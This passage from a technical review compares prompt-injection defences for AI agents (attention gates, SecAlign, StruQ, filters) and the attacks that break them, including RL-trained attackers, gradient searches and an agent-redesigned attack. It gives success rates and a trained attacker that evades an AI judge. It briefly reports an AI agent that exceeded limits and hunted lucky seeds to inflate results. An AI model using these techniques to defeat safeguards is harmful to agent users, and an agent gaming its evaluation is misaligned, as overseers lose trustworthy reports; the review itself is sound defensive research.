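where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) lies between 0 and 1. Like the bias in the rings, the added term acts as a multiplier on the token's weight before rescaling, and here the multiplier is σ(g). Suppose a head would put 45% of its attention on the user's request, 45% on an instruction planted in a web page and 10% on template tokens.

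| | Trusted | Untrusted | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight without gates | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Gate | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Weight after rescaling | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so the mechanism has 80 × 64 × 9 = 46,080 trainable numbers. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), the main defence compared with the gates in these tests, fine-tunes the same model using an adapter with 349 million. Both defences were trained on the same kind of data, which pairs an answer that follows the user with one that follows a planted instruction. But training the gates can only redirect the model's attention, not teach it anything new, and this affects its ordinary abilities.

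Giving each head its own gate also matters. Shilov and colleagues tried applying the same fixed gate to untrusted text in every head of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. When the gate cut the relative weight of untrusted tokens to about 24%, the attack success rate (ASR) of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo was still 11.1%. Cutting the weight to about 9% lowered the ASR to 1.5%, but the agent then completed only 50.8% of users' tasks under attack. With learned gates, the ASR was 1.1% and the agent completed 59.6%.

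### An attacker that learns from its successes

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the black-box attack, RL-Hammer. The attacker is a small Llama model that writes several versions of a planted instruction for a given goal, such as getting an agent to unlock a front door. The software puts each version into a tool result and checks whether the target model makes the intended tool call. The attacker needs only the target's outputs, but *Learning to Inject* (2026) notes that this kind of training requires being able to observe whether the planted action happened.

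Each version i earns a reward rᵢ, and the training compares it with the other versions in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

Training makes versions with a positive A more likely and versions with a negative A less likely. If two of eight versions get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, A is about +1.73 for the two successes and about −0.58 for each failure. If all eight fail, every A is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

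An attacker's early attempts against well-defended models nearly always fail, and Wen and colleagues found that when they trained RL-Hammer on such a model alone, its success rate stayed close to zero. They solved this by training it on an easy model and a robust one at the same time, with partial reward for fooling either. Some of the tricks it found on the easy model also worked on the robust one, and it could build on those. RL-Hammer then reached success rates of 98% against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5.

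The same method can train an attacker to avoid detection. An AI judge that screened for planted instructions caught 85% of the original attacks. After Wen and colleagues added a reward for getting past it, the judge caught none, and the attacks still worked 97% of the time. Source labels can't be evaded this way because they don't rely on a detector.

Shilov and colleagues trained separate attackers against the undefended, SecAlign and gated versions of two models, then tried every attacker on every version. The test used 100 new goals from InjecAgent, and an attack counted as successful if the agent's first tool call used the attacker's tool. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

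| Attacker trained against | GPT-OSS-20B, undefended | GPT-OSS-20B, SecAlign | GPT-OSS-20B, gates | Llama-3.3-70B, undefended | Llama-3.3-70B, SecAlign | Llama-3.3-70B, gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended version | 95 | 27 | 5 | 99 | 4 | 0 |
| SecAlign version | 97 | 85 | 10 | 99 | 82 | 1 |
| Gated version | 89 | 46 | 3 | 72 | 6 | 0 |

The highest attack success rates against the gates were 10% and 1%, compared with 85% and 82% against SecAlign. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6-Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, reached a 36% success rate on that model, so a small open model with gates did better here than a much newer commercial one.

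### Why the attacker learned so little

Attackers trained on the gated models did worse against the gates than attackers trained on SecAlign. An attack should work best on the system it trained against, so this suggests that training against the gates failed, which Shilov and colleagues also consider the likely explanation. On GPT-OSS-20B, the attacker succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts against the gated model. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, more than three quarters of its groups of eight attempts would have contained no successes.

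On Llama, training seems to have stalled completely. The attacker's success rate in training was 0.0% against the gated model and 100.0% against the easy model that accompanied it. Every version of an instruction therefore earned the same partial reward, so every A was zero and the attacker had no signal to learn from. The 0% and 1% in the table show that attacks developed elsewhere don't transfer to the gated Llama, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would hold up against an attacker that manages to learn on it.

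The attacker did learn in one case, when the researchers trained and tested it with GPT-OSS set to low effort, which makes the model reason less before it answers. The table above uses medium effort. At low effort, the attacker succeeded in 40% of its training attempts against the gates and on 36% of the new goals. Attackers trained and tested the same way reached 98% on the undefended model and 82% on SecAlign. The gates still helped a great deal, but 36% is a more realistic figure than 10% for an attacker who gets useful feedback. The attacker trained against the gates at low effort scored only 4% when the gated model reasoned at medium effort, so longer reasoning may be part of the protection.

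An attacker with a copy of the gated model could probably get around the lack of feedback. The gates are numbers, so the attacker could set them half open, train against that easier version, and close them in stages. This extends the idea of Wen and colleagues by using an easy model that is much closer to the real target. Shilov and colleagues report no such test. Better attackers than RL-Hammer may also exist already, since *PISmith* (2026) found RL-Hammer less effective on harder benchmarks, such as those with long documents.

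### A search algorithm rewritten by an AI agent

The white-box attack uses gradients to tell whether a change brings the model closer to the attacker's tool call, so it doesn't need occasional successes to guide it. In a prompt injection, white-box access means that the attacker has a copy of the model. The victim runs another copy that the attacker can't alter, so the attacker can't open its gates by hand. The attacker has to find text that works with the gates in place and plant it where the victim's agent will process it.

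*Claudini* (2026) automated the design of such searches. An AI agent gets a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and a script that scores new ones under a fixed computing budget. It repeatedly writes an algorithm, runs it and studies the result. The best algorithms it found succeeded on all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, while the best existing algorithm reached 82% after automatic tuning. Most of the improvement came from recombining published methods and adjusting their settings, so *Claudini* treats its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. It also argues that new defences should, at a minimum, withstand this kind of attack.

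Five of the six people who wrote that paper also worked on Heads of Security, so the designers knew the attack well. They had GPT-5.6-Sol improve one of the *Claudini* algorithms against the gated GPT-OSS-20B. The agent could inspect the weights, the gates, the gradients and every earlier result. The researchers fixed the computing budget, the random seed, the length of the added text and the test for success. This was sensible because one agent in the earlier work had started to exceed the length limit and search for lucky seeds when it ran out of real improvements.

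Over 50 trials, the agent tested its algorithms on the same six AgentDojo cases. The version the researchers selected, V38, succeeded on three. It starts with a blend of many possible tokens at each position, which gradients can adjust smoothly, and gradually narrows each blend to a single token. It also keeps the best complete texts found so far and tries replacing individual tokens in them. Another version made the attacker's tool call more probable on average than V38 did, but the model never made the call, so selecting by this average alone would have led to the wrong algorithm.

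V38 then attacked 100 new cases from each of two benchmarks, with a budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per case. On AgentDojo, it needed about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations to reach a 50% success rate against the gates, compared with 2.2 to 2.3 × 10¹⁶ against the undefended model and SecAlign. On InjecAgent, the gates raised the number of operations needed for the same success rate from between 0.85 and 0.95 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁶. Across the two benchmarks, the gates increased the computation needed by a factor of roughly 2.6 to 3.6, while SecAlign made almost no difference on either.

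By the end of its budget, the attack had found at least one text that worked in 90% of the InjecAgent cases against the gates, compared with 95% against the undefended model and 100% against SecAlign. Counting a case as broken after a single success is reasonable because an attacker can test candidate texts on a private copy before planting one.

The original *Claudini* algorithm had succeeded against the gates in only 2% of the same InjecAgent cases with the same budget, and the redesign raised this to 90%. If the designers had stopped at the original algorithm, they could have reported a nearly perfect result against a state-of-the-art white-box attack. Much of the gain was general, because success against the undefended model also rose, from 31% to 95%. Even so, the episode shows that a low ASR can be largely due to a lack of effort on the attack.

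V38 may not be the strongest possible attack on the gates. It only minimises the error in predicting the attacker's tool call, so, as with the attacks on the rings, a search that also rewarded planted text for drawing attention might do better. None of the agent's 13 later versions beat V38 on the six development cases, but that may reflect the agent's limits more than the gates' strength.

The compute advantage is also uncertain on larger models. Attacking Llama-3.3-70B takes so much compute that the researchers tested only 20 AgentDojo cases, and they allowed 50 times as many operations for each. V38 succeeded on 12 cases against the undefended model, 6 against SecAlign and 7 against the gates. Both defences seem to help, but the test is too small to rank them.

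### What three times the cost is worth

Computer security researchers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) proposes a similar measure for jailbreaks, the number of arithmetic operations an attack uses before it succeeds on half of the requests. For a model with N parameters, processing L tokens takes about 2NL operations, and computing gradients takes about 4NL more. GPT-OSS-20B uses roughly 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so one pass over a 1,000-token prompt with gradients takes about 1.8 × 10¹³ operations. The budget for V38 allows about 5,500 such passes.

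Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, rather than impossible. That's reasonable, since much of computer security works this way, but it depends on the total computing an attack needs as well as how much the gates multiply it. A graphics processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, well below the peak speed of current data-centre models, would need about ten minutes to reach 50% on AgentDojo with the gates, and just under four minutes without them. The extra six minutes won't deter someone who stands to steal thousands of dollars through a company's agent.

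Nasr and colleagues compare such defences with ciphers. Each extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key but barely slows down the legitimate user, so a long enough key can put an attack beyond current technology. Nobody has shown that gates, or any other change to a language model, have a setting that can make attacks so much harder with so little effect on legitimate use. Closing the gates further would make an attack harder by some unknown amount, and it would also stop the agent from using its tools' output.

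A threefold increase matters more to an attacker with many targets. V38 searches for a new text for every case, so someone attacking 100,000 different agents would face the increase 100,000 times. By contrast, Wen and colleagues found that a trained attacker often settles on the same opening and closing sentences for every goal, and anyone could reuse those sentences with almost no extra work. But training the attacker takes many queries to the target, which a commercial provider might notice and block.

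The compute an attacker needs also depends on which attack works with the least compute, and that may not be the attack the researchers measured. In the experiments of Ehghaghi and colleagues, GCG needed about 504 trillion operations to succeed on half of the requests to one safety-trained model, while ready-made jailbreak templates needed about 26 trillion. Tripling the compute GCG needed would have made no difference to an attacker who used the templates. For Heads of Security, fixed attacks rarely work, so the effective attack that needs the least compute could be a better-trained version of RL-Hammer, and how much compute that would need is unknown.

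Operation counts can also mislead in comparisons between models. GCG needed 20 times as many operations on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters as on one with 0.5 billion, but each pass through the larger model takes about 14 times as many operations. The comparison between GPT-OSS with and without gates avoids this problem because the gates add almost no computation.

Keeping the weights secret may hinder attackers more than the gates do. An attacker without the weights would have to run the search on another model and hope that the resulting text also works on the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG text optimised on one open model succeeded on only 15% of requests to another. Publishers of open-weight models can't keep their weights secret, and researchers have so far tested the gates only on such models.

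### Tasks the agent no longer completes

The gates and SecAlign both protect agents well against fixed attacks. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B in percent, with task completion measured without an attack. AgentDyn uses the same software as AgentDojo, but with shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, SecAlign | Tasks completed, gates | ASR, undefended | ASR, SecAlign | ASR, gates |
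|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.7 | 67.0 | 58.5 | 23.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| AgentDyn | 33.7 | 41.7 | 18.3 | 18.5 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| WASP | 66.5 | 62.7 | 62.2 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

The gated agent completed barely half as many AgentDyn tasks as the undefended one. Shilov and colleagues don't explain the drop. Perhaps these tasks more often require the agent to follow instructions in a tool's output, which the gates discourage. The researchers acknowledge that their method isn't meant for such tasks.

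GPT-OSS-20B shows the same trade-off. The researchers trained four versions of the gates, from mild to strict. The mildest completed 55.0% of AgentDyn tasks with an ASR of 8.9%, and the strictest completed 41.7% with an ASR of 0.9%. Without gates, the figures were 58.3% and 38.2%. The paper's main results for this model come from the strictest version, so a company that chose a milder one to keep its agent useful may not get the same resistance to RL-Hammer or V38.

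The gates reduced accuracy on ordinary question answering much less than SecAlign did. SecAlign's largest failures came on few-shot prompts, a common format that puts worked examples before the real question. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B, in percent.

| Version | GSM8K, no example | GSM8K, one example | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.0 | 93.7 | 84.5 | 82.8 |
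| SecAlign | 92.2 | 2.0 | 84.5 | 28.4 |
| Gates | 92.9 | 93.2 | 85.0 | 82.4 |

SecAlign often answered one of the MMLU examples instead of the final question. When the researchers put each example in its own turn, accuracy recovered to 81.7%. SecAlign made similar mistakes in real conversations. In one, the user asked about Thai food, then asked for a chocolate chip cookie recipe, and finally asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie. SecAlign answered the second request with a recipe for Pad Thai and then continued that recipe.

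These failures probably occurred because the training data contained only single exchanges. With 349 million trainable parameters, the model could learn to follow the first instruction, a rule that works in training but fails in longer conversations. The gates learned from the same data but had far less capacity to pick up such a rule. Shilov and colleagues think more varied data might fix SecAlign, so the result is evidence about training on narrow data, not evidence of a permanent defect in fine-tuning.

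ASIDE, Zverev and colleagues' design that rotates the embeddings of data tokens, did far worse with tools. On GPT-OSS-20B, it completed about 10% of AgentDojo tasks and no AgentDyn tasks. In 79 of 95 AgentDojo tasks run without an attack, the model received no output from any tool. In one of these, it wrote that it was fetching a to-do list and then stopped. Its ASR of 0% on both benchmarks is therefore little evidence that it resists attacks.

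The rotation itself seems to cause the drop in task completion. A version fine-tuned on the same ordinary data without the rotation still completed 64% of the AgentDojo tasks, while the matching version with it completed 8%. However, ASIDE was not designed for tool use or for a reasoning model like this one. The researchers tried several ways of adapting it and chose the best, but they had more reason to perfect their own method than a rival's.

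### Heads that turn towards untrusted text

Most of the learned gates reduce attention to untrusted text, but some do the opposite. To measure this for a given head, Shilov and colleagues compare its two gates for a trusted token that attends to other text:

Δ = log(gate on trusted text) − log(gate on untrusted text).

With gates of 0.9 and 0.3, Δ is log 3, or about 1.1, and the head shifts towards trusted text. With gates of 0.5 and 0.8, Δ is about −0.47, and the head shifts towards untrusted text. Training against planted instructions still produced some heads of the second kind. The researchers suspected that these heads help the model notice an attack, which it can't do without processing the text.

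They tested this on GPT-OSS-20B with an email assistant that was supposed to summarise messages and flag any instructions planted in them. They switched the gates off in one group of heads at a time. The table shows how often, in percent, the assistant sent the email the attacker wanted and how often it flagged the attack.

| Gates in use | Sent the attacker's email | Flagged the attack |
|---|---|---|
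| None | 0.86 | 11.03 |
| Only in heads that turn away from untrusted text | 0.31 | 3.60 |
| Only in heads that turn towards untrusted text | 0.32 | 28.20 |
| All | 0.37 | 3.11 |

The gates that turn heads towards untrusted text more than doubled the rate of warnings, which supports the researchers' guess. With all the gates in use, though, the other group had the stronger effect, and the assistant flagged attacks less than a third as often as it had with no gates. It usually ignored the planted instruction without warning the user. A company that finds and blocks attackers using these warnings would lose most of them.

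There is too little evidence to justify keeping only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text. That version sent the attacker's email about as rarely as the full design and gave nine times as many warnings, but it was facing fixed attacks that succeeded less than 1% of the time even without gates. Testing against such weak attacks barely helps to tell a strong defence from a weak one. Shilov and colleagues don't report results for that version against RL-Hammer or V38, and closer attention to an attacker's text could easily make an optimised attack more effective.

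## Attacks by independent researchers on published defences

In nearly all the attacks described so far, designers were testing their own mechanisms. They know those mechanisms best, but they also have a reason to stop attacking once the results look good. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025; USENIX Security 2026), Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

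The team wasn't entirely independent of the defences it tested. Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the automated search attack, had helped design StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff, who helped organise the human contest, had published Prompt Sandwiching. Both defences failed badly, so there is little sign that these ties weakened the attacks.

### Twelve defences and one loop

Every attack was a version of the search loop described earlier, and the researchers chose the version they expected to work best against each defence. The table gives the ASR of the automated attack on each defence. The researchers tested Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters on Gemini-2.5 Pro, and MELON on Llama-3.3-70B.

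| Defence | How it works | Attack | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Delimiters separate trusted text from outside text | Search | 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The software repeats the user's request after the outside text | Search | 95 |
| RPO | An optimised text in the prompt discourages harmful answers | Reinforcement learning | 98 |
| Circuit Breakers | Training disrupts the hidden states behind harmful answers | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
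| StruQ | Reserved tokens mark data, and training teaches the model to ignore instructions there | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| Meta SecAlign | Training uses pairs of secure and insecure answers | Search | 96 |
| PromptGuard | Stand-alone filter | Search | 94 |
| Protect AI | Stand-alone filter | Search | 90 |
| Model Armor | Stand-alone filter | Search | 90 |
| PIGuard | Stand-alone filter | Search | 71 |
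| Data Sentinel | A detector model has to repeat a secret key despite the outside text | Reinforcement learning | over 80 |
| MELON | A second run without the user's request exposes planted tool calls | Search | 95 |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted, which was about as high as it was without a defence.

In the search attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro wrote eight new versions of a planted instruction at a time. A second model scored each result from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure would not have shown which failed attempts came close. The search ran on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, with up to 800 queries for each.

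### A defence that acts on hidden states

Circuit Breakers, which Zou and colleagues published in 2024, works closest to the model's internals. It fine-tunes the model so that harmful text no longer produces the hidden states it used to. If h₀ is a hidden state in the original model and h is the same state in the new one, the loss on harmful text is

max(0, cos(h, h₀)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With h₀ = (4, 3) and h = (−3, 4), the vectors are at right angles and the loss is zero. On harmless text, a second loss keeps h close to h₀. A model that starts a harmful answer should therefore lose its thread, and it often produces nonsense instead.

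Nasr and colleagues used the attacker trained by reinforcement learning against this design and got harmful answers to every HarmBench request they tried, even though the design has no detector to fool and no switch to turn off. It isn't clear whether the successful prompts avoided the disruption of the hidden states or produced harmful answers despite it.

The attacker's reward combined the probability of a harmful target text with a score from HarmBench's classifier. An attacker can learn to raise such a reward without doing any real harm. Against StruQ, for example, it learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the model more likely to echo it. The researchers therefore checked every successful attack by hand.

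### Teaching a model to ignore instructions in data

StruQ uses reserved tokens to divide each input into an instruction, data and a response. A filter deletes these tokens from outside text, so an attacker can't forge them. The designers then fine-tune the model on examples that include planted instructions. For an input x with a planted instruction, the loss is

−log p(y_w | x),

where y_w is an answer that follows the real instruction.

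Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that this loss teaches the model which answer to give but not which one to avoid. SecAlign adds a second answer, y_l, which follows the planted instruction, and trains the model to prefer the first. It uses a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the loss

−log σ(β[log(p(y_w | x)/p₀(y_w | x)) − log(p(y_l | x)/p₀(y_l | x))]).

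p₀ is the model before this training, β is a constant and σ is the function that turns a number into a probability. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2 (about 0.69). If β is 0.1 and training makes the good answer e¹⁰ times more likely and the bad one e²⁰ times less likely, the loss falls to about 0.05. Changes this large are normal, because the probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

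In the designers' tests, hand-written attacks on SecAlign never succeeded, and optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. StruQ had already failed more than half the time against GCG, the gradient-guided token search. Meta SecAlign applies an improved version of SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B. According to *Learning to Inject*, the improved version varies the position of the planted instruction in training and uses the model's own answers as targets.

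Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ in every case they tested, usually by imitating a system prompt in ordinary words, which doesn't require the reserved tokens. Meta SecAlign's designers had reported an attack success rate of 2% with AgentDojo's standard fixed attack, but the search attack raised it to 96%. The defence did slow the search down. The first success took a median of 37 queries, compared with 14 for the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B.

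### A defence tested mainly on one phrase

In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (May 2025), Jia, Shao and colleagues had already criticised the original evaluations of StruQ and SecAlign for relying mainly on one planted instruction, which told the model to print the word "Hacked". They repeated the tests with planted tasks from seven kinds of language work, such as spam detection and summarising, and with exam questions from MMLU.

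The table shows how well each version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct performed the attacker's task, on a scale from 0 to 1. To structure the planted text, the adaptive search uses ordinary tokens whose embeddings resemble those of the reserved tokens.

| Model | Language tasks, fixed attack | Language tasks, GCG | Language tasks, adaptive GCG | MMLU, fixed attack | MMLU, GCG | MMLU, adaptive GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
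| Original | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The weakest part of Jia and colleagues' case is their conclusion that even the fixed attack has some effect. On multiple-choice questions, a model that ignores the attack but gets the real question wrong can match the attacker's answer by accident, which may account for much of the 0.10 and 0.14. Accidental matches can't explain the GCG results, although those come from only 50 language tasks and 25 exam questions.

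The defended models were also less capable. On the ordinary language tasks, the original model scored 0.65, StruQ 0.54 and SecAlign 0.48. A judge preferred SecAlign's answers to the original model's only 36% of the time, and StruQ's 22%. The designers had missed this because they compared defended and undefended models by measuring each against a much older reference model. Two models can do equally well against that reference and both be worse than the model a developer would otherwise use.

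### Using attention to guide the search

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, began by investigating why GCG had done so badly against SecAlign. They ran it twice on each of 50 examples, once using gradients to pick candidate replacement tokens and once picking them at random. On average, the gradients made almost no difference. When GCG fails against a defence, the cause may therefore be GCG's weakness more than the defence's strength.

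Their own attack, ASTRA, uses white-box access to give the search an easier goal. A model that saw only the planted instruction would follow it, so ASTRA first looks for tokens that make the attention heads concentrate on that instruction, giving the most weight to the heads that most affect the attacker's target output. An ordinary GCG search then starts from those tokens.

The table shows ASRs in percent for 40 examples on two models trained with SecAlign.

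| Tokens the attacker may add | Llama-3-8B, GCG | Llama-3-8B, ASTRA | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 75.0 |
| 25 | 32.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| 30 | 35.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| 35 | 45.0 | 72.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 |

Adding five tokens nearly tripled ASTRA's success on Llama. Pandya and colleagues attribute this to the number of tokens, but their position also changed. In the 20-token attack, all the tokens came after the planted instruction, while the longer attacks placed the extra tokens before it. Whichever change was responsible, the original evaluation had tested only one arrangement, which happened to favour the defence.

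ASTRA has serious limits as a real-world attack. It assumes that the attacker knows the whole prompt, including the user's request. It was aimed only at the word "Hacked", the narrow target that Jia and colleagues criticised, and it runs about half as fast as GCG.

### Filters, and a detector that reads attention

The filters faced the same search attack as Meta SecAlign. The table gives results for Gemini-2.5 Pro, with rates in percent. The last column is the median number of queries before the first success.

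| Filter | Tasks completed without attack | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 46 |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep this partial resistance if someone tuned it to an acceptable rate of false alarms. PromptGuard barely reduced the number of tasks the agent completed, but it almost never stopped an attack, even the fixed one.

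Jia and colleagues attacked Attention Tracker, a detector that is more like the ones in gates. It uses a model's own attention patterns to judge whether something has drawn the model away from the user's instruction. On the language tasks, it caught every fixed attack. The researchers then searched for text that would keep the detector's score normal and produce the attacker's answer. When the search could also change the wording of the planted instruction, the detector missed 96% of the attacks. On the MMLU questions, it missed all of them. Every attack that got past the detector also made the model do what the attacker wanted.

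MELON relies on attackers not knowing how it works. It runs the agent a second time with a hidden dummy task in place of the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B without any information about this design. Given a full description, it found instructions that took effect only in the real run, and its success rate rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret therefore gave some protection, but much less than the designers had hoped.

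### People against the search algorithm

Participants in the human contest beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 challenges where people and the automated search faced the same scenario and defence, people succeeded on 100% and the search on 69%. The best participant needed as few as 50 queries.

The automated search came closer to matching individual experts. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the search did better than the other two. The search was run only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think that several independent runs would have helped it considerably, since its results varied a lot from run to run.

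The useful result from the human attacks is whether anyone broke a defence at all. The share of submissions that succeeded is a poor measure, because the prizes rewarded the shortest successful prompt and people who had found one attack kept submitting trimmed versions of it. The higher success rate on Gemini-2.5 Flash with Spotlighting (43.7% of submissions, compared with 28.8% without it) is therefore not good evidence that the defence helped the attackers.

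### Attacks and repairs in 2026

Much of the independent work in 2026 has continued to target Meta SecAlign, which is easy to attack because its weights are public. *PISmith* trained a small attacker model on 100 examples from one set of questions. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, the attacker succeeded against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign 87% of the time on its first try and 100% of the time within ten tries. The attack algorithms in *Claudini* came from a search on unrelated models and had never been tuned for prompt injection, but they broke the 70-billion-parameter version in every test case.

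*PISmith* also addresses a problem that has made some defences look strong. An attacker that rarely succeeds tends to copy its few successes too closely and stop exploring. *PISmith* rewards variety when this happens and gives rare successes extra weight. That might help against the gated GPT-OSS-20B in Heads of Security, where the attacker rarely succeeded in training, but probably not against the gated Llama-3.3-70B, where it never succeeded.

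*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested a delayed attack, in which the user's next message triggers a planted instruction. Meta SecAlign stopped all the immediate attacks, but 11.8% of the delayed ones succeeded. Its training had covered only single exchanges, and when the instruction took effect, the newest message was a harmless one from the user.

Sizhe Chen, who led the work on StruQ and SecAlign, accepts that adaptive attacks break Meta SecAlign more than 95% of the time. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to training the model on only weak, fixed attacks. Their new procedure searches for a strong attack on each training example, making up to 240 attempts against the current version of the model.

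The second is the reference model p₀ in the loss. The undefended model is quite likely to follow a planted instruction, so DPO sets a low standard by rewarding the new model for being less likely to do so. SecPO computes p₀ from the same prompt without the planted instruction. The new model then has to make the bad answer less likely than it is for the undefended model when there is no attack.

The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B with the old and new methods and ran Nasr and colleagues' search attack on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with 800 attempts each. The attack success rate was 81.3% for the undefended model, 78.8% with the old method and 8.8% with the new one. Performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Both changes to the method helped on a separate benchmark, where a similar search succeeded 93.7% of the time against the old method, 60.9% after training on the stronger attacks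 alone and 13.3% after adding the new loss.

This is the best result so far for any method that only retrains a model to resist prompt injection, and it fits a prediction in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Nasr and colleagues argued there, from experience with image classifiers, that training helps against adaptive attacks only if someone optimises the attacks during training. But the designers again ran the tests themselves. The 8.8% rate represents 7 successes in 80, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%. The main tests also exclude attackers who have the model's weights, even though the researchers published those weights.

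Many of the attacks that still worked presented the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a project's installation notes required the agent to create an extra file with weak cryptography, and the agent did so while fixing the problem the user had asked about.

### What defenders say in reply

The attacks that broke these defences were cheap enough for an attacker with a limited budget, even though Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power. Chen and colleagues released a version of the search that costs less than $200 for all 80 scenarios, or under $2.50 each, even if every attempt fails. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing prompt injection, reports that its own adaptive attack takes about eight seconds per case. The attack needed 4.6 rounds on average against the training method behind Meta SecAlign and between one and two against six other defences.

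The objection is stronger for defences that make attacks much more expensive. With SecPO, the median cost of a successful search rose from $2.56 to $13.20, although only seven attacks succeeded. To compare such costs fairly, Ehghaghi and colleagues count the computation used by the attacker's model, the judge and the target. A provider might also notice hundreds of failed attempts, unless the attacker practised on a private copy of the model.

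Defenders can also object that the twelve results aren't comparable, and Nasr and colleagues agree. They used different attacks and followed each defence's original benchmark where they could, so the attack success rates of 100% against Circuit Breakers and 96% against Meta SecAlign don't show which defence is stronger. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that even studies with the same prompts and judges often don't control each attack's budget. These differences are a good reason not to rank the defences, but one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness.

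Where the study's results can be compared, they sometimes favour the defences more than its conclusions do. The AgentDojo results are comparable because all the tests used the same search and scenarios. Nasr and colleagues write that prompting defences made models no more robust, yet Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because the search's results vary a lot between runs.

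The most practical reply is that a defence can be useful without stopping experts. On the same scenarios, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 35% of the time against Llama-3.3-70B and 5% against Meta SecAlign. Someone who plants the same untested text on thousands of web pages would achieve much less against Meta SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues accept this argument for filters, which they call useful but limited. But the benefit depends on the filter, since PromptGuard left the 35% success rate unchanged. The benefit may also shrink once experts publish attacks that anyone can copy.

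### What carries over to bits, gates and labels

None of the twelve defences has a safety bit, a gated adapter or a label on every token. As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have published an attack on Safe Transformer, *CLEAR*, the gate of Bosco and Srinivasan, the rings of Zhang and colleagues or Heads of Security. Kariyappa and Suh came closest to an independent attack when they ran GCG against role vectors added at the input, a rival to their own design. For the rest, conclusions can only be drawn by analogy from the independent attacks on other defences.

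The analogy is strongest for detectors. Safe Transformer's encoder and the gate in *CLEAR* are classifiers trained on a fixed collection of prompts, as most of the filters were. Attacks defeated Attention Tracker despite its access to the model's internal states, and Circuit Breakers even though it acts on hidden states. An attacker could also run the black-box searches against a safety bit or a gate without knowing that it was there.

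All four filters and Attention Tracker were tested against prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, the planted action can look innocent. Sending an email, for example, is harmful only because the user didn't ask for it. A jailbreak has to get harmful content out of the model, so the request may be harder to disguise. The only two jailbreak defences among the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, have no detector, so the study did not test whether an attacker can fool a harm detector and still get a harmful answer. Bosco and Srinivasan tested this on their own gate, and harmless padding was enough to do both on Falcon-Mamba.

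The search against the filters also received their confidence scores. A safety bit would reveal only whether the model refused, which gives an attacker less information. This might slow an attack, but the attackers who beat Circuit Breakers and Meta SecAlign had no detector score either. The low attack success rates that Safe Transformer and *CLEAR* reported for fixed prompts would probably not stay low under this kind of search, though how far they would rise is unknown.

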